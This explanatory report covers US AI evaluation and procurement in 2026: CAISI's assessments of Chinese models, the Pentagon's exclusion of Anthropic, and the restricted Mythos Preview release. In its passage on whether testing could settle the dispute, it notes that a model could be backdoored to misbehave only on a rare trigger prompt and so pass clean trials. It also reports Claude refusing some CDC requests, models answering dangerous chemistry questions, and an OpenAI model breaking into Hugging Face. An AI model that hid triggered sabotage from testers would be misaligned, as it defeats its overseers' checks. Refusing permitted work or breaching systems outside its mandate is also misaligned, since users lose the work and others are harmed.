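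The report found that one American model, which Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies as GPT-5 mini, matched the best DeepSeek model for 35% less on average. In April 2026, however, CAISI tested a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, and found it cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI's publication of that result in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) counts against the suspicion that it reports only results that favour American companies.

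Other reports included findings that a quick test would miss. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, from December 2025, found that censorship in a Moonshot model depended heavily on the language testers used. The model agreed with about 26% of the Communist Party's talking points when asked in Chinese and 7% when asked in English.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model refused most openly malicious cyber requests, even when testers added a public jailbreak. But it never refused when given ten tasks that involved building exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws), so an attacker who didn't reveal his intentions would have met few refusals.

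That report compares safeguards tested under different conditions. CAISI tested the American models as the public receives them, including any filters that run outside the model. It ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights, without anything Z.ai may add to its own service, and warned that tests of the service might give different results. Testing the downloaded weights is a fair test of what someone gets by downloading GLM-5.2.

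### How CAISI measures the gap with China

CAISI's main finding about DeepSeek V4 Pro was that it trailed the American frontier by about eight months. The method comes from item response theory, which psychologists developed to compare students who sit an exam. The AI models are the students and the benchmark tasks are the questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ. The probability *p* that the model solves the task is

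*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(δ − θ))

CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the scores. A model's odds of success on a task, *p*/(1 − *p*), equal exp(θ − δ), where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. When two models attempt the same task, the ratio of their odds therefore depends only on the difference in their abilities.

CAISI reports ability on a scale where 400 points mean a tenfold difference in the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times better. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI estimates the lag between them by finding when American models reached DeepSeek V4 Pro's level. It performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

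The formula assumes that a single number describes how good a model is at everything, and the scores show how rough that assumption is.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench (software, non-public) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
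| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning, semi-private) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | 32% | 46% | 71% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on one mathematics test but fell well behind it on abstract reasoning and cyber tasks. CAISI gives its five subject areas equal weight, and a different mix would change its estimate of how far the model lags. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose for its own report, the model looked about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old.

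CAISI's choice of benchmarks is more trustworthy because it committed to them before seeing the results, and because DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained on the questions in the two non-public tests. Prior exposure to the questions cannot explain the whole difference, since DeepSeek V4 Pro also did poorly on the public cyber benchmark. However, that score is less certain than the others because CAISI estimated it from a sample of the tasks.

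The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* interpreted the report as showing a widening gap, and suggested that CAISI probably has a political agenda. It cited an independent index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, on which the gap had stayed about the same. NIST's written findings give the eight-month lag but don't claim that it is growing.

CAISI's next report, on GLM-5.2, implied a shorter lag. Z.ai released that model in June 2026, and CAISI rated it level with GPT-5.2, from December 2025, on overall ability. On cyber tasks it was level with Opus 4.6, then four months old. The British figures are similar. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro trail by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, compared with 6 to 10 months for leading open models through most of 2025. The similar results make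 a large bias in CAISI's cyber measurements unlikely, although the check is not fully independent because AISI and CAISI work together.

### Effects on buyers and policy

CAISI can ask an American developer to fix a problem before release. It has no such relationship with DeepSeek or Z.ai, so a report on their models can only have an effect by influencing its readers, mainly customers and other officials.

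There is little sign that the DeepSeek reports deterred customers. In July 2026, almost ten months after the first report, American companies were increasingly moving to cheaper Chinese models, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*.

Officials considered going further but mostly decided against it. Straight Arrow News, citing Axios, reports that the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese AI companies to its Entity List, which would have required Americans to get a licence to use their software. In 2025 the National Security Agency (NSA) and the White House cyber office considered an advisory discouraging American companies from using Chinese models. The White House also discussed an order that would have let companies host such models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who worried about stifling innovation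 defeated these proposals. Straight Arrow News does not connect the decisions to CAISI's findings. Separately from its public reports, CAISI has an agreement to support the evaluation of models when the federal government buys them.

### The instruction to stop publishing

The White House replaced CAISI's director before it intervened in the centre's reports. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director in April 2026, and the White House removed him after four days. Some officials attributed his removal to the administration's feud with Anthropic. Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term, replaced Burns.

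Less than a week after CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, the Commerce Department deleted the announcement from its website. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* reported the deletion on 11 May and said that neither the department nor the White House had immediately explained it. A month later, *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, cited people familiar with the matter as saying that White House officials had told CAISI to take the announcement down while they completed an executive order on AI.

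Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. By the following week, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government implemented the order. CAISI could still test models and advise other agencies.

Officials were also competing over who should judge new models. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had pushed for evaluations to give more weight to security. Some of their colleagues were upset because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A national security memo issued the same week listed security officials in its section on AI threats, but not CAISI.

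OpenAI spoke to officials about preserving CAISI's power and publicly called for the centre to have more resources and responsibilities. This support may reflect OpenAI's view of the alternative as much as its view of CAISI, since a developer could reasonably prefer a technical office it already knows to security agencies that might delay a release.

Transformer reports that CAISI played only a peripheral part in that summer's decisions to restrict Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and to delay OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Its staff appear to have tested one of the Anthropic models days before the government forced it offline, but to have had little influence on the outcome.

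In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme for coordinating reports of software vulnerabilities across federal agencies, and did not name CAISI among the participants. Fall resigned later that month after three months in the job, and the administration gave no reason, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. Arvind Raman, the Commerce Department official who oversees CAISI, took over temporarily. In November CAISI still had no permanent director.

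### What CAISI has published since June

For Chinese models, the halt lasted only about six weeks. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) came out on 17 July. A joint assessment with AISI, covering Moonshot's Kimi K3, followed on 23 July. NIST also lists an item on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August.

The Kimi K3 assessment was unusually quick, so network owners could read the findings before anyone could download the model. Moonshot had launched it on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, in 1 of 10 attempts. It reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models.

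The testers also used ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. In the worst outcome, an attacker can run any code on the target. Kimi K3 never achieved this, while the leading models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying. The testers could run only some of their usual cyber tests because of the way the model was hosted, and its overall cyber rating is based on ExploitBench alone.

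CAISI has published much less about American models, and this started before the June instruction. NIST's list of updates, which is not exhaustive, includes no report devoted to an American model since the centre became CAISI in 2025. The list does include two joint pre-deployment tests with the British institute, but the centre ran both under the Biden administration.

CAISI's reports on Chinese models still include some results for American models as comparisons. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, Claude Mythos Preview scored 57% on ExploitBench with its outer safeguards off, GPT-5.5 scored 41%, Opus 4.8 scored 38% and GLM-5.2 scored 21%. These scores show how good the American models are at building exploits, but not how well their developers responded to anything CAISI found before release.

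NIST released the GLM-5.2 assessment without saying whether officials had lifted the June instruction or made an exception for Chinese models. An exception would fit the AI Action Plan, which asks for reports on such models. The Associated Press report of 8 November that the centre had stopped publishing its research was too broad.

On 16 October the centre, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency also issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during AI training and testing, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Later that month the centre's partner Scale AI, a company that builds tests and training data, published a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions that have both harmless and dangerous uses. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, and FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*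 reports that they usually answered even when they recognised a question as potentially dangerous. CAISI's own pre-deployment findings remained private.

### The case for secrecy and the case for publication

Officials said they needed to implement the executive order, which could justify a delay but does not explain why results should stay secret. There are better reasons for secrecy. If a report ranks models by their ability to break into networks, attackers can see which ones to use or steal. Details of how a safeguard fails could help people get round it before the developer fixes it. If intelligence agencies contribute to a test, the results might reveal what the agencies know about a threat. Developers may also share more with a tester that does not publish its findings.

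Test questions need protection too, because models can learn a widely distributed test, as Max Fenkell of Scale told FedScoop.

Most of these are reasons to leave out details or to wait. CAISI already publishes scores on its software and hijacking tests without releasing the tests, and it keeps its questions on sensitive biology private. Withholding US reports also achieves less when the UK's AISI publishes its own. AISI has reported how OpenAI's strongest models, with their safeguards off, attacked a hardened network, which is about as sensitive as a summary result gets.

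Published evaluations let the public check developers' claims. For example, Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, its own private software test. CAISI has not published a comparable report on an American model since 2025. Companies hire outside evaluators, but the Associated Press notes that they can limit the evaluators' access and disregard their findings.

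Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute in New York, told the Associated Press that decisions with such large public consequences should be explained in public. The October guidance similarly recommends that developers share details of AI incidents with the public as early as feasible, where appropriate. CAISI could follow the same principle by publishing summary scores for American models once the developers have had time to fix the problems it found.

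### Congress and the White House

In August members of Congress began to ask why the reports had stopped, according to Associated Press. Five Democratic senators also wrote to the administration on 3 August about its unexplained restrictions on access to new models. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reports that they warned a "black-box" process could push customers towards Chinese models. They asked for an unclassified reply within 30 days and said that evaluating frontier models rigorously and predictably would ultimately need a statute.

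The dispute then moved from CAISI's reports to its independence. In November, the Associated Press cited two anonymous former government officials as saying that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Some critics fear that the administration could alter or mute findings in deference to the technology industry. Others think that working closer to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money.

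CAISI was never as independent as a court, because it belongs to a department whose secretary serves the president. But it had some distance from the White House, and it let technical staff report what they measured. An informal reporting line makes that harder to verify, because there may be no record of who asked for a change. Outsiders can check an evaluation of a Chinese model by downloading the weights and repeating the test, but they cannot do this for an unpublished evaluation of an unreleased American model.

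## The government as buyer: testing, contracts and the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

A government that buys AI can set conditions for a developer without passing a law, because the developer agrees to them by signing the contract. The developer can refuse and lose the sale, so the government's influence depends on how much the developer wants the sale. Officials can also test products before using them, keep lists of approved products and exclude suppliers they distrust.

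Anthropic had years of experience with the first three before the Pentagon excluded it. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies began using the company's Claude models in 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In June 2025 Claude received the highest authorisation for unclassified work under FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies. A month later the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

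The Pentagon also tests each new Claude model before using it. Its staff and outside cloud companies give the model prompts that resemble the intended work, then compare its behaviour with that of earlier models and with human answers. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests. Unlike CAISI, the Pentagon decides for itself whether to use the model, so the developer can lose a customer if the results are bad.

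### The right to test

A contract can also forbid the buyer to test what it buys. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes an AI startup that offered its new product to a prominent, unnamed law school. The licence prohibited any "test or review" of the system, even by the school's standing AI committee and its professors who study AI governance. The company removed the clause after last-minute negotiations. Ho and colleagues think the clause may have been standard in the company's contracts, in which case less careful customers have probably signed it.

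A federal agency has less freedom to accept such a clause because of two memos that the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. M-25-21 covers "high-impact" AI, a category that replaced the Biden administration's "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI. Before deploying such a system, an agency must test it under realistic conditions and write an assessment of its benefits and risks for an independent reviewer inside the agency to check. The agency must keep monitoring the system after deployment. M-25-22 directs agencies to make sure their contracts allow all this.

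These memos bind agencies and affect developers only through contracts. A president can replace them without Congress, as Trump's OMB did with Biden's versions. They also address a narrower question than CAISI does. An agency that buys a system to process benefit claims needs to know whether it handles claims correctly, but the answer reveals little about whether the underlying model could help someone attack a power grid.

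CAISI's work with the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, could bring the two kinds of testing closer together. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the two agencies became partners in March 2026 to develop approaches to evaluating AI systems. If many agencies adopted the same methods, developers would have a commercial reason to do well on the tests. But Edwards mentions no rule that a model must pass a CAISI test before an agency can buy it.

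On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Defense Department (the administration calls it the Department of War), ordered his staff to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services. Unlike the OMB memos, which protect the buyer's ability to check a product, this term prevents the seller from restricting lawful uses of it. Government purchasing can therefore push developers to drop safeguards as well as to add them.

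### Two limits on military use

Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon was already looser than its commercial one. It permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. When the Pentagon told the company in autumn 2025 to remove every restriction, Anthropic agreed to drop all but those two.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave mainly practical reasons in his emails to the Pentagon. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate, so a lawful use could still collect far more about Americans than anyone intended.

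Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The disagreement was largely about who would decide which uses to allow. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, recalled Anthropic's leaders saying in December that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the company's limits.

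The Pentagon's best argument is that a commander may have no time to consult a supplier, and that voters can remove the officials who direct the military but not the executives of an AI company. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions. He claimed only the right not to sell Claude for two uses. He also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and Hegseth told him the department had many to choose from.

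### From an ultimatum to a ban

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. If it refused, he said, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, its partners or any other agency. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both essential and a danger to national security.

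Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but allowed a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation on X. He also declared that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

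Civilian agencies acted within hours. GSA suspended all Anthropic models on USAi, its AI service for federal agencies, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude. The Treasury and the State Department followed, and no agency cited a failed test.

The Pentagon produced its formal justification after the announcement. Michael wrote a four-page memo dated 2 March, one business day later, and Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March. Michael was still negotiating on 4 March, when he emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and told him, "I think we are very close here." On 5 March the department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and extended the prohibition to contractors' work for the department.

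### Two statutes and two rulings

Hegseth invoked two procurement laws, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of them in different courts. Both laws let the Pentagon keep a supplier out of sensitive systems, but they define supply-chain risk differently.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who can pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that person might do | sabotage, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" a system | sabotage, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
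| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful, 25 September 2026, by 2 votes to 1 |
| Position in late November | Permanent injunction against the designation | Designation in force, rehearing request pending |

Lin held that § 3252 concerns covert acts such as hidden malicious code, and that a supplier who openly insists on contract terms is not an adversary. She also found that the Pentagon had skipped the law's safeguards. Its own regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract. The law also requires the secretary to tell Congress which less intrusive measures he considered, but Hegseth's letters to the committees mentioned none.

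Lin also ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's freedom of speech and had denied it due process by giving it no chance to respond beforehand. But she rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and found that several agencies, including NASA and the Commerce Department, had taken only interim steps.

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The case depended on the meaning of "manipulate" in Section 4713, a provision of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic argued that the surrounding words, "sabotage" and "maliciously", show that Congress meant only manipulation with bad intent. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, disagreed. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that Anthropic manipulates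 Claude's design when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) adds that the judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but considered them irrelevant under this law.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The law's wording allows the majority's reading, but that reading is broad. Every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so any of them could meet this definition if the Pentagon wanted a task its model refused to perform.

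### Could testing have settled the matter?

Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The government later abandoned that claim. A model on the Pentagon's systems does not change by itself, and Anthropic cannot see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The two limits in the usage policy were contractual promises that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing.

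The government's remaining concern was that Anthropic might secretly build something harmful into a future model. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests every model before using it and had not explained why its tests would miss such a change. Her answer is good but incomplete. A few hundred clean trials cannot rule out rare behaviour, as the calculation for AISI's tests showed, and a saboteur could train a model to misbehave only in response to an unusual prompt. But these limits apply to testing any supplier's models. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so the case for singling out Anthropic depended on whether officials trusted the company.

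The appeals court put more weight on what training can do. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), it was enough for the majority that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The judges also cited cases in which Claude had refused government requests. In 2025, for example, a commercial version refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic then worked to fix the problem. Such refusals are a problem for a customer, but testing can find this kind of fault.

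### A buyer's choice or a punishment

The government's lawyers argued that the Pentagon had reacted to Anthropic's contract position and would have assessed the same risk if the company had said nothing publicly. They pointed out that Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years and that officials acted only after he refused their terms. They also said that ordinary purchasing rules would not adequately cover cases where Anthropic is a subcontractor and Claude is part of another company's product. The D.C. Circuit agreed that the failed negotiations, not Anthropic's public statements, had led to the designation. It also excused the lack of advance notice on grounds of urgency, because the war with Iran began within days of the dispute.

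Anthropic called the designation retaliation for its views on AI safety, and Lin agreed. The record contains no mention of a supply-chain risk before the dispute became public. In his memo, Michael gave Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown. His optimistic email two days after the memo and the government's later talks with Anthropic about using its Mythos model are hard to reconcile with a belief that the company might sabotage military systems.

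The Pentagon stopped using Claude because it wanted to buy on its own terms, but that does not explain why Hegseth ordered military contractors to end all business with Anthropic, including business unrelated to the military. Once Claude was no longer used in Pentagon work, the order could do little to make military systems safer. The government's lawyers conceded that Hegseth had no statutory authority for the order and did not defend it in court.

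Lin based part of her ruling on the difference between the government acting as a customer and acting as a sovereign. US courts give the government more latitude over speech when it acts as an employer or customer. Ending a contract, or declining to award one, is a customer's decision. Lin held that a permanent ban across the government, combined with a "secondary boycott" that forbids other companies to deal with the target, is an exercise of sovereign power. Her earlier preliminary order had left the Pentagon free to switch suppliers by lawful means.

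The Pentagon's agreement with Anthropic was worth at most $200 million over two years, but Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would reduce its revenue in 2026 alone by several billion dollars. The company made this estimate for a lawsuit, but the government offered no evidence against it. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. One partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, which has no military role.

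### What the exclusion still covers

The surviving designation is narrower than the February announcements but goes further than a refusal to buy. Under it, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its own systems and forbid contractors from using it in their work for the department. ETV Bharat notes that the ruling does not bar Anthropic's products from the rest of the federal government.

Contractors may have to find out where their Pentagon work depends on Claude, even indirectly, report it, and stop using it if told to. This may also cover office functions such as administration, though Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects that to vary from case to case. A cautious contractor may find it simpler to drop Claude altogether, which would recreate some of the boycott that Lin struck down, even without an order.

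The government has also lost some use of Anthropic's tools. Court papers cite news reports that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, began deploying Mythos in April, a month after the designation. In June, the month of the export controls, parts of the agency lost access to the newer Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). Restricting an agency's own use of a model is closer to an ordinary buyer's decision than Hegseth's boycott was, but it can leave the agency without a tool it wants.

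### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. To illustrate this concern, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a logistics company that refuses to send employees into a war zone without enough protection would also be a supply-chain risk.

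The government opposed the request on 18 November, telling the court that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Courts seldom grant such rehearings, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks this one is likely because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending when he wrote on 20 November. In the California case, the government's appeal against Lin's preliminary order has been on hold since the spring because both sides asked to wait for the result in Washington.

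## Claude Mythos Preview: a developer limits its own release

On 7 April 2026, while Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court, it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to sell to the public. Anthropic's tests had shown that the model could find and exploit serious flaws in widely used software, so the company gave it only to organisations that would use it for cyber defence. Outside groups, including government testers, had examined the model beforehand, but Anthropic made the release decision.

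### How company frameworks tie safeguards to capabilities

Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a framework that sets out what the company will do if a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. The developer runs the tests and judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. It can therefore decide on a release without any official taking part.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyber-attacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each area has a High threshold and a Critical one. A model reaches the High threshold for cyber-attacks if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI must then tighten its own security and have strong safeguards against misuse before release. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development,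 and is supposed to halt development until it has specified them. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

OpenAI first had to apply the Critical rule in August 2026, to Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some training after another unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Smaller training runs continued. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating and declared its new safeguards sufficient. It released the model two days later but limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. The framework delayed Astra by some weeks. The rule calls for a halt, and OpenAI itself judged whether a partial pause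 satisfied it.

OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that the company was rewriting its risk framework in August 2026.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, has four thresholds: help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with new ones, AI systems in a position to sabotage important work, and AI that can automate research. For each, Anthropic sets out its own plans and what it thinks every developer should do. For instance, if a model could help someone with basic technical training make a known biological weapon, Anthropic promises filters on requests, controls on which users get exemptions, continual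 testing for jailbreaks, and tighter security. The chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" make the final decision. The board must also approve if the case for going ahead depends heavily on how risky other companies' models already are.

Until February 2026 the policy committed Anthropic to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. Anthropic dropped that commitment, arguing that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic expected the move away from hard commitments to upset some people, but pointed out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been able to revise them. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the policy institute GovAI thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow, but worried that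 other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own.

None of the four thresholds concerns cyber-attacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, a 245-page account of the model's tests, states in a footnote that the scaling policy did not require the company to withhold the model. Five days before the announcement, Anthropic (2026) had clarified that it could pause development whenever it saw fit, even if the policy did not require it. In the most prominent case of a developer withholding a model, the developer therefore acted at its own discretion.

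### What the tests found

Anthropic suspected during training that the model would be unusually capable. Before letting staff use it widely, the company spent 24 hours checking whether it might damage internal systems, a step it had not taken with any earlier model. Staff began using it on 24 February.

Some of the older tests had become too easy to be informative. Anthropic ran 35 exercises from Cybench, a public security benchmark, ten times each, and Mythos Preview solved them every time. On CyberGym, a model has to reproduce a known flaw in real open-source software from a short description. Mythos Preview succeeded on 83% of the 1,507 tasks, compared with 67% for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best.

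The model's ability to turn flaws into working attacks had improved much more. Anthropic had earlier worked with Mozilla to find flaws in its Firefox browser, and Opus 4.6 had exploited them only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic then turned the exercise into a formal test of 250 trials, in which Mythos Preview reliably recognised the most useful flaws and built working attacks from them. Nearly all its successes relied on the same two flaws, which Mozilla had already fixed, but it still outperformed the older models when Anthropic removed those two. The test left out the browser's outer defences, so a success did not mean that the model could take over an ordinary user's computer.

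Outside the benchmarks, Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could discover and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers with little human guidance. AISI also found it more capable than earlier models, most clearly on AISI's simulated company network. In Anthropic's tests on ExploitBench, the set of browser flaws that CAISI also uses, Mythos Preview scored 69% and Anthropic's later public model, Opus 4.8, scored 40%. CAISI measured a smaller but still large gap between the two models.

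Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* distinguishes finding a flaw from building an attack that uses it. The evidence for a leap in capability is better for building attacks. Anthropic accepts that many publicly available models can find large numbers of flaws, although not the most sophisticated ones.

Anthropic withheld the model largely because these skills are as useful to attackers as to defenders. The risk from new kinds of biological weapon was not a reason, because Anthropic thought it would stay low even with a general release. In May it added that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model.

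### Who got the model, and on what terms

Anthropic named the restricted release Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists the launch partners as Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

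Partners could use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic monitored their use for signs of misuse, such as attempts to build self-spreading malware, but did not block any requests, because defenders often need to do the same things as attackers. It promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. The list price was $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

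Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws by 22 May. Cloudflare, which runs much of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. A more thorough search may explain some of that increase. The model also helped one partner bank stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million.

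Anthropic itself used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and its figures for them show where the work slows down.

| Serious flaws in open-source software, by 22 May 2026 | Number |
| --- | --- |
| The model's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Of those checked, real flaws | 1,587 |
| Of those checked, real and confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
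| Reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The human checks confirmed about 62% of the flaws the model had rated as serious. If partners relied on the model's ratings for their own software, their total of ten thousand is probably too high as well. Anthropic published few details of the partners' findings because describing unpatched flaws would help attackers.

Maintainers had fixed only 14% of the serious flaws Anthropic reported. Some of that delay is normal, since maintainers usually have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and Anthropic may have missed unannounced patches. But many maintainers are volunteers, and several asked the company to report flaws more slowly. Mythos Preview had made flaws easier to find without making them much easier to fix, at least for maintainers without a large company's staff.

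### The White House objects

In late April Anthropic wanted to give about 70 more companies access to Mythos, for a total of about 120. The White House opposed the plan, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). An administration official confirmed this to Bloomberg (Lowenkron and Anderson, *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*).

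The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* attributes the opposition to security concerns and a shortage of computing power. The security concern is easy to understand, because every new user is another way for access to leak. Anthropic rejected the claim of a shortage, telling reporters that "compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). It also described its talks with the government about new partners as collaborative. Computing power did limit the company by June, when it planned to remove its next model from subscription plans after two weeks until it had more capacity. But 70 extra organisations would have needed far less computing power than a mass market does.

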